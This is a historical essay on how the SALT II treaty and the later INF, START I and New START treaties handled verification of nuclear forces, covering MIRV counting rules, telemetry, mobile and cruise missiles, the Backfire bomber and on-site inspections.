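
According to Kissinger, Gromyko refused on principle at Vladivostok to accept any lower ceilings within the 1,320 limit. The treaty ended up with two. The tighter one covered land-based missiles, which the Americans feared most because they threatened American silos. The reason for singling out ICBMs was strategic, since analysts could count submarine tubes about as well as silos.

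The two governments also agreed on a data base of their forces, which neither had provided in 1972. They were to update it at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission.

### From one test flight to every silo of a type

The treaty's rules for deciding which launchers were MIRVed build on one another:

1. If a side has flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counts as MIRVed, even if some carry only one.
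2. If a launcher contains or launches a missile of that type, it counts as a MIRV launcher.
3. Every other launcher of the same type then counts too, whatever it holds. Test and training launchers are exempt.
4. A launcher leaves the MIRV count only when its owner dismantles or converts it under agreed procedures.

An analyst therefore needs to recognise a MIRV test, connect the missile to a type of launcher, and count launchers of that type. The rules may overcount MIRVed missiles, but they rarely undercount them unless a side hides the evidence for one of those steps. To protect the second step, the treaty banned concealing "the association between ICBMs and launchers during testing". It also banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification, which removed one possible use of the 1972 exemption for existing building practices.

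If a side altered its launchers in future, those for MIRVed missiles had to look different from the rest, as did submarines with such launchers. A silo under conversion counted toward the MIRV total as soon as the purpose of the work was clear, and a converted submarine counted when it next went to sea.

SALT II also filled a gap in the Interim Agreement by banning rapid-reload systems for ICBM launchers and the storage of spare missiles at launch sites.

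### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule about launcher types disadvantaged the Soviet Union at two missile fields in Ukraine. Together they had 180 silos, all of the type American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. But intelligence indicated that some held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs. Towards the end of the Ford administration, Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that there was "no hard evidence on the mix".

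Soviet negotiators said that most of the 180 held missiles without MIRVs. American satellites could not confirm this, and even if it was true, crews could have swapped the missiles later. Iklé still thought it a major step forward that the Soviets were discussing particular fields.

The Soviets eventually accepted the stricter count. A common understanding attached to the treaty names both places and counts all the ICBM launchers there toward the MIRV ceilings. If the Soviet description was accurate and the mix had not changed, more than 90 silos without MIRVs counted toward the ceiling of 820, using up at least 11 per cent of it.

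SALT II treated the American fields more leniently. The United States declared 550 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, which matches the number of Minuteman IIIs it had planned to deploy, including the 50 at Malmstrom. The other 150 silos at Malmstrom were evidently not counted, although American officials had said in 1975 that Minuteman II and III silos looked the same from outside. A rule based only on what satellites could see would have counted those silos too. Schlesinger had argued in 1975 that the Soviets had other ways of checking, including American officials' testimony to Congress. That may be why the Soviets accepted the exception, or they may have traded it for something else.

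### Making aircraft show their status

Aircraft raised the same difficulty, because one airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane. Counting every aircraft of a bomber type would have included many that could not attack anything. The negotiators therefore agreed that an aircraft of a heavy bomber type could be excluded if it had "functionally related observable differences", which are features visible to satellites that indicate whether the aircraft can perform a bomber's mission.

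The words "functionally related" matter because a visible difference may not affect what an aircraft can do. Satellites could see a red stripe painted on a tanker, but the tanker could still drop bombs if it had a bomb bay. If a government removed the bomb bay and its doors, the missing doors would indicate that the aircraft was not a bomber and make it harder to use as one. Putting them back would take time and might be visible.

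The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a type of heavy bomber, as tankers. It promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty entering into force.

The treaty used a weaker test to decide whether existing heavy bombers carried long-range cruise missiles. A B-52 without them only had to look different from a B-52 with them, even if the difference did not affect what the aircraft could do. The B-52 without them still counted towards the 2,250 limit but not the 1,320 limit.

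The negotiators made one exception by name, for the Tu-142, a Soviet submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to the Tu-95 bomber. The treaty declared the Tu-142 in its existing form to be a different type and required no functional differences. This looks more like a bargain than an application of the general principle.

### The implied ceiling on warheads

SALT II limited how many warheads each missile could carry, but not the total number of warheads. For each existing type of ICBM, the limit was the largest number of warheads its owner had flight-tested on it by 1 May 1979. This was ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19 and four for the SS-17. The limit for all submarine missiles was 14, because the United States had tested its Poseidon missile with that many.

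A limit based on testing is easier to check than one based on what missiles carry. According to the Mershon Center paper, analysts could count the released warheads by radar and could also infer their number from the dispenser's movements. The treaty counted those movements, so an SS-18 whose dispenser made eleven manoeuvres to aim and release warheads broke the rule even if it released no eleventh warhead. This closed the loophole that had worried the Verification Panel in 1975.

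SALT II also barred each side from shrinking existing warheads to make room for more. On existing types of MIRVed ICBM, a warhead could not weigh less than the lightest already tested on that type. If an existing ICBM type carried a single warhead and had a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half the missile's throw-weight, which left less room for a hidden MIRV.

Together with the ceilings on launchers, these limits imply a maximum number of warheads. If a side has *N*<sub>i</sub> launchers for missile type *i*, and each missile of that type may carry *w*<sub>i</sub> warheads, the maximum is

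$$W_{\max} = \sum_i N_i w_i$$

Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner against the treaty, did part of this calculation at the time in her column *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*. She subtracted the 308 Soviet SS-18s from the 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers allowed, leaving 512. Under these limits, the Soviets could have put SS-19s in all 512 and filled the rest of their 1,200 places with submarine missiles carrying seven warheads each, the most they had tested.

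| Soviet MIRVed missiles | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 | 512 | 6 | 3,072 |
| Submarine missiles | 380 | 7 | 2,660 |
| All | 1,200 | | 8,812 |

That leaves 1,050 places under the overall ceiling of 2,250. If single-warhead missiles filled them all, the total would be 9,862 warheads. The estimate given earlier for about 1980, which also leaves out bombers, was 5,500, so on these assumptions the Soviet missile force could have added almost 80 per cent more warheads without breaking the treaty. The legal maximum was higher still, because if the Soviet Union had developed a submarine missile with 14 warheads, the same 380 tubes would have held another 2,660.

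American forces were closer to their limit. In a common understanding, the United States said it would not test or deploy Minuteman III with more than three warheads during the treaty, although it had tested the missile with seven. At three each, its 550 Minuteman IIIs could carry 1,650 warheads, and its 496 MIRVed submarine missiles could carry 6,944 at 14 each. Another 664 single-warhead missiles bring the total to 9,258, about 27 per cent above the earlier estimate of 7,300. Nearly all the difference arises because the earlier estimate was based on a normal load of ten warheads per submarine missile instead of 14.

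These ceilings were loose, but the limits per missile prevented increases that launcher ceilings alone would have allowed. If the Soviets had managed to put 20 warheads on each SS-18, they would have gained 3,080 warheads without building any new silos. The treaty prohibited that but still allowed each side several thousand new warheads, so a government that wanted a large increase had little need to cheat.

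### Limits on missile weight and new types

A missile's throw-weight determines how many warheads it could carry if a treaty collapsed. SALT II left in place the American disadvantage in throw-weight that had worried Schlesinger, but limited how much that disadvantage could grow.

The line between light and heavy ICBMs now depended on launch-weight and throw-weight. A missile was heavy if it exceeded the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed. In 1975 Kissinger had suggested drawing this line at the SS-19, the missile whose size had caused the dispute over the 1972 freeze. By the earlier American definition the SS-19 was heavy, so this would solve the problem by accepting it as light. (SALT II also replaced the vague 1972 rule on silo dimensions with a limit of 32 per cent on extra volume.)

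Heavy missiles could not exceed the launch-weight or throw-weight of the heaviest one already deployed. The United States had no heavy missiles and could not convert its silos to hold them, so the treaty preserved a Soviet monopoly. Schlafly emphasized this. Verification was not the reason for the monopoly, since American satellites could have monitored a ban on the SS-18 just as easily.

Each side could also test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light and carry no more than ten warheads. Without a definition of "new", a government could have called almost any missile an improved version of an old one. The treaty counted an ICBM as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent.

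As an invented example, take a missile 20 metres long and 2 metres across, with a launch-weight of 100 tonnes and a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms. A modified version could gain one metre in length, 10 centimetres in diameter, five tonnes in launch-weight and 100 kilograms in throw-weight. If it grew by the full amount in both length and diameter, its volume would rise by

$$1.05 \times 1.05^2 - 1 \approx 0.16$$

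or 16 per cent. But filling that space with propellant of the same density would push the launch-weight far past the 5 per cent limit. The negotiators had learned from 1972, when a rule on outside dimensions of silos had left the missiles almost free to grow.

Five per cent is a small difference to measure from abroad. If American analysts could estimate throw-weight only to within 10 per cent, their estimate for the old missile in the example could be wrong by 200 kilograms, twice the permitted change. The agreed data base would not help, because it listed numbers of launchers and aircraft but not missile weights. Comparing two missiles might be easier than estimating the throw-weight of either, since the same sensors would probably make similar errors on both. Even so, the United States could be much less certain about a 5 per cent change in throw-weight than about a new silo.

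### Telemetry and the loss of the Iranian stations

Much of the evidence about weight came from telemetry, which the Soviets could encrypt. At the 1975 meeting, Kissinger opposed raising encryption with them because "we would have to explain too much about our intelligence". Schlesinger suggested a vaguer promise not to change flight-test procedures, which might have given the Americans some leverage without mentioning interception.

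By 1979 the Americans had decided to be more direct. A common understanding to Article XV of SALT II lets each side transmit telemetry however it likes, including in code, but bans "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever it impedes verification.

The rule did not specify which data were needed for verification. A test missile sends many kinds of readings, and some, such as internal temperatures, might have no bearing on any limit. If the Soviets encrypted a disputed channel, the Americans would have to show that they needed its data. Doing so could reveal which signals they could read and what they learned from them. Kissinger had kept quiet in 1975 for the same reason.

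The United States then lost some of its best listening positions. After the Iranian revolution in early 1979 it had to give up its stations in northern Iran, which had monitored tests from the Soviet launch site at Tyuratam. Their value came from being close. The Earth's curve hides a rising missile from a distant station, and if the station is at distance *d*, the missile stays below its horizon until it reaches a height of roughly

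$$h = \frac{d^2}{2R}$$

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from north-eastern Iran to Tyuratam, the missile comes into view at about 80 kilometres up. At 2,000 kilometres, closer to the distance from eastern Turkey, it does so at about 310 kilometres, when most of its powered flight is over. Data from the earlier part of the flight help analysts work out launch-weight and throw-weight.

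The Mershon Center paper lists other sources besides the Iranian stations, including radars that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere, infrared sensors on satellites, ships near the impact area, and satellites that collected telemetry. None of these depended on Iran, and neither did photographs of silos and submarines. Most evidence about the number of warheads came from the end of the flight, near the impact area. Losing the stations therefore hampered checks on the weight limits and the 5 per cent rule much more than checks on the ceilings on MIRVed launchers.

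### The argument in the Senate

The government had already conceded that some cheating might escape notice. Applying the standard of adequate verification, the State Department told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1978 that under the prospective terms of SALT II the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. The Heritage Foundation replied that Congress would be much less likely to approve a treaty that the government admitted the Soviets could evade even in part.

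The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence issued the main congressional assessment, *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979), in October. Both sides of the debate could use it. The White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a statement released on 5 October, said the findings confirmed that monitoring was good enough to support the administration's view that the treaty was adequately verifiable. But *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (Mohr, 1979) cited Senate sources who said the committee had praised American monitoring of the Soviet military without reaching a firm conclusion on verifying the treaty.

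These accounts are compatible. Monitoring means detecting what the other side does, and an intelligence committee can assess how well its agencies do it. Whether that monitoring is adequate also depends on how much undetected cheating a country can safely tolerate. The White House was careful to attribute the judgement of adequacy to the administration and not to the committee.

According to the White House, the committee also found that the treaty helped the United States monitor the forces it limited, since the Soviets could conceal much more without a treaty. This was a good argument to make to people who thought American intelligence was already weak, because rejecting SALT II would not bring back the Iranian stations but would free the Soviets to encrypt all their telemetry and build shelters over their silos.

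Other critics thought the debate focused too much on sensors. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* argued that the most serious problems were interpreting the evidence and enforcing compliance, not collecting information. The SS-19 is a fair example. The United States had detected the missile and knew roughly how big it was, but had no agreed limit to enforce. SALT II set that limit, but could not guarantee a response if the Soviets exceeded it.

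Although the Senate never voted on the treaty, both countries honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Obligations with deadlines counted from the treaty's entry into force, such as the visible changes to the 31 Soviet tankers, never became legally due.

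## Mobile missiles, cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber

SALT II's counting rules depended on analysts finding an object and recognising its type. A mobile missile can move between photographs, and cruise missiles with very different ranges and warheads can look the same from outside. Analysts could easily find and count the Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire, but the two governments disagreed about whether it was the kind of bomber the treaty should limit.

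### From a protest to a temporary ban

A mobile ICBM travels on a truck or railway car instead of sitting in a fixed silo, so it is hard to target and hard to count. The United States wanted SALT I to ban mobile launchers, but the Soviet Union strongly resisted. On 20 May 1972 the American delegation withdrew its proposal for a ban and declared instead that the United States would consider any deployment of land-mobile ICBM launchers during the Interim Agreement inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

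The Soviets had not agreed to this or to the American definition of a heavy missile. Perry reports that when a senator raised Soviet departures from American unilateral statements, Schlesinger replied that he was not sure "what binding force that has on the Soviets".

The Vladivostok terms allowed mobile ICBMs and counted them towards the ceiling of 2,400. *Vladivostok and Beyond*, a 1975 law article by Firmage and Henry, reports that the United States published its understanding that both sides must keep such missiles in the open, where satellites could see them. Keeping them in the open would have made them easier to count but removed much of the reason for having mobile missiles.

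A numerical limit is hard to verify because analysts do not know what share of the launchers they are seeing. If they find 120 and 60 per cent of the force was in the open that day, the total is 200, but if only half was, it is 240. Under a complete ban, such as the one on mobile missile defences, one confirmed sighting is enough to prove a violation. Perry therefore thought a ban might be credibly verifiable and a numerical limit probably not. He still worried that analysts might miss a carefully disguised deployment under a ban, because a mobile missile's parts are small enough to move on ordinary roads and railways.

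In March 1977 Cyrus Vance, Carter's Secretary of State, proposed a ban on mobile ICBMs in Moscow. By 1979, however, the United States was planning a mobile ICBM called MX and no longer wanted a permanent ban. The two governments had already agreed to put some disputed subjects into a short Protocol and leave their longer-term treatment to SALT III, according to the history reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation. The *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (Office of the Historian, 1979) prohibits deploying mobile ICBM launchers, or flight-testing ICBMs from them, until 31 December 1981.

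After the Protocol expired, mobile launchers would have counted under the treaty's ordinary ceilings unless the two sides agreed to keep them banned. Perry thought nobody could check a numerical limit of this kind. Only mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs were banned for the whole life of the treaty. The MX did not fly until 1983, so the Protocol would have constrained the Americans very little. A permanent ban would have been easier to verify, so the American wish for a mobile missile better explains why the ban was temporary.

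### The SS-16 and the SS-20

The Soviet Union already had a mobile ICBM close to deployment, the SS-16, a light missile with three stages and one warhead. In January 1975 Colby told Ford that the SS-16 could be ready, and that a new intermediate-range missile, the SS-20, appeared to have been developed from it. The SS-20 had two stages, and its range was a little short of the 5,500 kilometres that made a missile an ICBM, so SALT II did not count it.

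The Verification Panel saw that the two missiles might use the same launcher. Kissinger's talking points for that month's meeting dismissed the problem as unlikely to arise and advised against raising it with the Soviets. Two years later, Perry listed quick conversion of the SS-20 among American worries, writing that a two-stage missile "can rather easily become a three-stage ICBM".

SALT II dealt with this by banning the SS-16. For the life of the treaty, the Soviet Union would not produce, test or deploy the missile, or produce its third stage, its warhead vehicle or the device that aimed that vehicle. Both sides also promised not to convert launchers of shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers, or test them for that purpose.

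Satellites could not detect third stages inside a factory. The United States had objected to a Soviet proposal to ban MIRV production in 1970 for much the same reason. A ban on tests was easier to check, but it came late. The SS-16 was already at or near the end of its development by 1975.

The treaty's rule about launcher types was also a deterrent here, because firing one SS-16 from an SS-20 launcher would have brought the whole SS-20 force under the ceiling. This gave the Soviets a good reason not to test the combination where the Americans could see it, but it did nothing to prevent a hidden stock of third stages. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that activity at the Plesetsk test range was a probable violation of the SS-16 ban, while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous.

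### Missile shelters with openings in the roof

The Americans tried to solve the counting problem for their own mobile missile by changing how they would deploy it. In September 1979 Carter announced a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, one missile for every 23 shelters. He listed verifiability among the requirements and hoped to set a precedent for mobile missiles on both sides.

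The plan had to let the Soviets count the missiles without learning where they were. From time to time, crews would uncover openings in the shelter roofs so that the Soviets could see by satellite that each group had one missile and 22 empty shelters. The crews would then close the roofs and move the missile under cover, using decoys so that observers could not tell which shelter it had entered.

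Someone could still have brought in extra missiles after the roofs closed. To make this difficult, the planners intended to assemble the missiles at a designated site, bring them in on very large transporters along special roads, and then block the roads. An extra missile would have needed a similar journey, and satellites would have had a fair chance of detecting that journey.

The treaty limited the number of missiles, but the United States needed to keep their location secret. This was an answer to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a picture of an arrangement that lasted only a few hours would not help an attacker much.

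The shelters also depended on limits on Soviet warheads. Under SALT II, the Soviets could have put 6,152 warheads on 820 MIRVed ICBMs, on the assumptions used earlier. Aiming one at each shelter would have used up

$$\frac{4{,}600}{6{,}152}\approx 75\%$$

of them to destroy at most 200 missiles. Doubling the SS-18's permitted load would have given the Soviets enough extra warheads to cover two-thirds of the shelters a second time. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, before the Americans expected to finish building.

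Moscow could also argue that each shelter was an additional fixed ICBM launcher, which SALT II banned. The United States answered that the launcher travelled with the missile and the shelter only housed it.

Even if the design had worked, the Soviets could have kept their own mobile missiles in forests and garages, because the treaty did not require them to copy it. Ronald Reagan cancelled the shelters in October 1981, so the Soviets never used satellites to count an MX force this way.

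### Cruise missiles and the 600-kilometre line

A cruise missile is a small, pilotless jet aircraft that flies low to its target. Robert O'Neill, introducing Huisken's monograph on the weapon's role in SALT II, wrote that one cannot reliably deduce its range or warhead from its exterior, its test flights or what carries it. Perry went further, arguing that no feasible inspection could credibly establish the range. If he was right, the Soviet refusal to admit inspectors was not the main obstacle to verifying it.

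A standard approximation for the range of an aircraft shows why:

$$R = K\,\ln\!\left(\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the weight at launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the weight once the fuel has run out, and *K* depends on speed, engine and aerodynamics. In an invented example where *K* is 4,500 kilometres, a missile weighs 1,200 kilograms at launch, including 150 of fuel and a conventional warhead of 450, and flies about 600 kilometres. If a nuclear warhead of 130 kilograms replaces the conventional one and half the weight saved is used for fuel, the missile weighs 1,040 kilograms at launch and 730 when empty. Its range rises to about 1,600 kilometres, and its outside need not change.

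SALT II nevertheless set a range threshold of 600 kilometres for cruise missiles. The figure came from Vladivostok, where the two sides had agreed to count certain long-range missiles carried by bombers. The Soviets thought this included cruise missiles, while the Americans thought it meant ballistic missiles only. In January 1975 American officials were prepared to offer to count only air-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometres. Papers Past's *Brezhnev says U.S. has stalled talks*, a newspaper report from May 1977, put the positions at about 2,400 kilometres for the Americans and 580 for the Soviets. Moscow argued that a cruise missile launched near its territory had the same effect as an ICBM launched from the United States. The final figure was much closer to the Soviet position, and nobody had shown that it was easier to verify.

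The agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* define range as the distance a missile can fly before its fuel runs out, measured along its path over the ground. After a single test beyond 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Shorter-range missiles were exempt if they were visibly different from long-range ones. But if a missile had flown only 500 kilometres in tests, the other side might suspect that it could fly farther and would struggle to prove it.

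The limit applied to conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. Carter at first wanted to exempt American conventional missiles. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) reports that in November 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked what would happen if the Soviets put supposedly conventional cruise missiles on Backfires. The Americans could have had little confidence that the missiles were not nuclear, and Carter gave way. In this case the limit became broader because the negotiators could not check the distinction they would otherwise have drawn.

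### Counting the bombers that carried them

The United States particularly wanted cruise missiles for its bombers. The 1975 briefing papers described them as insurance against Soviet fighters and radar aircraft that might intercept a B-52 several hundred miles from the Soviet border. Cruise missiles became more important in 1977, when Carter cancelled the B-1, the intended successor to the B-52.

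SALT II counted each heavy bomber equipped for air-launched cruise missiles with a range over 600 kilometres once under the ceiling of 1,320, however many missiles it carried. Analysts could recognise these bombers by their visible differences from other bombers, whereas crews could store the missiles in any large building. If each missile had counted separately, as the Soviets had wanted, 120 American bombers with 20 missiles each would have filled the entire original ceiling of 2,400.

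*Reckless Concession*, a hostile newspaper column in the CIA's files, complained during the talks that even this rule would leave too little room for the new weapon. With 1,286 MIRVed missiles deployed or planned, the United States would have had room for only 34 bombers carrying it. The final treaty capped MIRVed missiles at 1,200, which left room for at least 120 bombers. With the 1,046 MIRVed missiles it had in June 1979, the United States could have had up to 274.

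Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, no existing type of heavy bomber could carry more than 20 long-range cruise missiles, and the average across all bombers equipped for them could not exceed 28. At 20 each, 274 bombers could have carried 5,480 missiles. Each bomber counted as carrying the most missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped to carry, so analysts did not have to look inside each one.

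The negotiators also anticipated that cargo planes could be filled with cruise missiles. They banned converting aircraft other than bombers to carry long-range cruise missiles, or testing the missiles from them, with an exemption for up to 16 test aircraft on each side. The treaty still did not limit how many missiles a side could manufacture and store, so a bomber that survived its first mission might have been reloaded.

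Almost any warship or large truck might carry cruise missiles, so counting carriers would not have worked for sea- and ground-launched missiles. The Protocol instead banned deployment of those with ranges over 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. It allowed flight tests, except of missiles whose warheads could separate and hit different targets. Perry had thought a complete ban on cruise missiles could "conceivably be policed" if both sides accepted the absence of testing and training as evidence of compliance, but the negotiators gave up that evidence by allowing tests.

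They also protected American plans. The United States did not send ground-launched cruise missiles to Europe until late 1983, so it could develop them throughout the ban. Critics still worried about a lasting limit. *Reckless Concession* objected on grounds of geography rather than verification, complaining that at such short ranges, missiles launched from the sea could reach few Soviet targets but 125 million Americans.

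### The bomber that everyone could see

American intelligence had watched the Backfire almost from the start. Observers first saw a prototype at Kazan, in the Soviet Union, in July 1970. By January 1975 the Soviets had built about 40, and the Americans had photographed them at both air force and naval bases. (They are still easy to find. In June 2025, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, Ukrainian drones destroyed at least four parked Backfires, and satellite pictures showed wreckage within a day.)

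The argument was about how far the Backfire could fly. American agencies agreed that it had at least a marginal ability to reach the United States without refuelling, on a one-way flight at high altitude. The crew might then have landed in Cuba. The CIA estimated a substantially shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency did, and several more years of studies did not settle the difference.

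A more precise estimate of the Backfire's range would not have helped much, because range depends on the mission. The bomber had a probe for refuelling in the air, and Perry pointed out that kits could quickly turn almost any large aircraft into a tanker. In November 1977 Vance and Warnke told senators that the United States could detect the Soviets pairing Backfires with tankers. They may have been right about regular peacetime training, but a government preparing for war could leave the pairing until the last moment.

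Kissinger's 1975 papers described the Backfire as equal in capability to the Soviet Bison, which both sides accepted as a heavy bomber. SALT II listed the Bison by name and left out the Backfire. If the treaty had included the Backfire, each one would have displaced a Soviet missile or another bomber, and American analysts expected as many as 250 in Long Range Aviation, the Soviet bomber force, by 1985. The Soviets would also have reopened the question of American aircraft in Europe. By 1977 Brezhnev had told two American administrations that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, and he regarded the matter as a point of personal honour.

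There were also serious arguments for leaving the Backfire out. The Soviets had divided their Backfires almost equally between naval units and bomber units suited to targets around the Soviet Union's borders. Officials in the Defense Secretary's office thought that in an intercontinental war the bomber could only hit targets that Soviet ICBMs had already destroyed. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to count it, because the Soviets could change their plans for the bomber faster than they could change its capabilities.

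### Thirty a year

On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement, outside the treaty, that the Backfire was a medium bomber. He assured Carter that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the aircraft intercontinental capability, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not increase the rate of production.

The statement gave no figure for that rate. Carter asked whether it was 30 a year, and Gromyko refused to answer. According to Croker, the quarrel ran into the next day, when Carter pounded the table and Brezhnev confirmed the number. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential.

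The promise about range made little sense to Americans who believed the Backfire already had the capability Moscow was promising not to add. When Carter said that a significant upgrade would be inconsistent with the assurance, the Soviets answered that American interpretations did not bind them. In November 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee proposed making ratification depend on explicit Soviet agreement that Brezhnev's statements were legally binding, but the full Senate never voted on the proposal.

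The production limit was more useful, because analysts could watch the factory and count aircraft at the bases. At 30 a year, the Soviets could add about 195 between the signing and the end of 1985. But Senator Carl Levin wondered whether building 31 or 32 in one year would be grounds for abandoning the treaty, and it is hard to imagine a president doing so over one extra aircraft. By 1983 American analysts were concerned that output might have exceeded the limit, and the CIA produced *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* in response.

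The range assurance also protected only the United States. Croker quotes the line "a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans." If the Soviets kept their promise, they could still use the aircraft for the missions that worried America's allies.

### Four ways around the counting problem

| Response | Example | What satellites could check | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
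| Ban the class | SS-16 | Tests and openly deployed missiles | Third stages in factories or storage |
| Count the carrier | Air-launched cruise missiles | Bombers equipped for them | Spare missiles |
| Redesign the weapon's deployment | MX | Missiles in open shelters | Mobile missiles on a side that chose another design |
| Accept a political assurance | Backfire | Approximate production and peacetime bases | Wartime missions |

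The Soviets could have exploited the Backfire gap fastest, because they needed only to change the crews' orders, although tankers and training would have helped on longer missions. To turn SS-20s into a useful ICBM force, they would have needed third stages, suitable warheads and some confidence that the combination worked. But a few hundred bombers that took hours to arrive posed much less danger to American silos than new ICBMs would have. The weakest of the four arrangements therefore covered a weapon about which an American misjudgment would have been least dangerous.

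The MX plan came closest to giving both sides an accurate count of mobile missiles without inspectors. It also placed the heaviest burden on the side being watched, which would have had to build thousands of shelters and periodically open them to its opponent's satellites. The United States was willing to consider this because it wanted a missile that could survive an attack and thought that keeping the missile's location secret was enough to protect it.

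## Limits on missiles and warheads once inspectors were admitted

In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases, after refusing for four decades. The treaties that followed help test whether SALT capped launchers because satellites could count them. If that was the reason, the two governments should have begun to cap missiles and warheads once they could also inspect each other's bases and factories. They did, but the test is rough because Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted smaller forces as well as more openness, and the Cold War was ending.

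### The INF Treaty and the factory gate

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and required each side to destroy the missiles as well as their launchers. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

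In the data exchanged with the treaty, the Soviets listed 650 SS-20 missiles but had only 405 deployed. A limit on deployed launchers would not have covered the other 245.

Production was the hardest thing to check. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a mobile ICBM that the treaty allowed, but its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant for years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The equipment at such sites included weight sensors and X-ray scanners (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025).

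Even this treaty did not limit warheads. Before destroying a missile, a country could remove its nuclear device and keep it. The United States dropped its demand to inspect any suspicious site once the Soviet Union had accepted a total ban, which is easier to check than a ceiling. American agencies were also reluctant to admit Soviet inspectors to their own secret sites.

### Warheads by attribution

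The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The warhead limit applied to "attributed" warheads, meaning that each missile of a given type counted as carrying a set number, as under SALT II's counting rules.

SALT II could have capped total warheads without inspectors. It already set a maximum number of warheads for each missile type, so its negotiators could have multiplied those maximums by the number of launchers and limited the total. The lack of inspectors therefore cannot fully explain why SALT II had no such cap. Inspectors became important when a side declared that a missile carried fewer warheads than it could hold, because flight tests could not confirm the lower number.

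START I also made it harder to build a large missile, declare a small load and add warheads later. If *T* is the throw-weight of a new type of missile and *w* is the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, the attributed number *n* generally had to satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{0.4\,T}{w}$$

with the right-hand side rounded down. The treaty text, as reproduced by the human rights organisation Equipo Nizkor, applies this rule to new types with a single warhead and to those with an existing design of multiple-warhead front section. As an invented example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a 150-kilogram warhead gives 2.67, so it would count as carrying at least two warheads even if it carried one.

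Throw-weight now also had its own ceiling of 3,600 tonnes, which the Soviet Union could meet only by cutting its total by nearly half. So that each side could check the other's throw-weight, the two exchanged tapes of their telemetry and largely stopped encrypting it. This also removed Kissinger's 1975 worry about revealing what the Americans could intercept.

Inspectors tracked mobile missiles, which Perry had thought nobody could count reliably, partly by monitoring the factory. START I continued the monitoring at Votkinsk and capped spare missiles for mobile launchers at 250. If inspectors know the starting stock and see every missile leave the plant, they can add the new missiles, subtract those fired or destroyed, and get the number that should exist. To keep a hidden force, a country would then need a second factory or an undeclared stock.

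Much of the inspection was simple. The State Department's *Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists five 30-metre and ten 3-metre measuring tapes for each American team. Satellites also remained useful. After cutting up B-52 bombers with a 13,000-pound steel blade, American crews left the pieces in the open for three months so Russian satellites could photograph them.

Attribution gave numbers that were easy to check but often far from the real ones, as in 2009, the treaty's last year.

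| | Count under START I | Outside estimate of operational forces |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles and bombers | 1,188 | 851 |
| American warheads | 5,916 | 2,202 |
| Russian missiles and bombers | 809 | 620 |
| Russian warheads | 3,897 | 2,787 |

The American warhead count was about 2.7 times the estimate. Missiles often carried fewer warheads than the treaty attributed to them, and launchers no longer in use still counted until their owner eliminated them under the agreed procedures.

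### How a New START warhead inspection worked

New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of the number attributed to it. Each side declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, were on each deployed missile. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. Each year, a side could make up to ten inspections at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

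A warhead inspection went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors gave as little as 32 hours' notice that they were coming, and named the base only after they had arrived in the country.
2. The host had an hour to stop movements at the base.
3. The inspectors chose one deployed missile.
4. The host opened the launcher and showed them the missile's front section there, or took it to another building while they watched the vehicles and equipment involved.
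5. A cover hid the shape of the re-entry vehicles, so the inspectors counted the bumps and compared the total with the declaration.
6. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

The State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* for START I gives inspectors the right to keep the top of the silo or launch tube in view so that nobody can secretly remove a re-entry vehicle.

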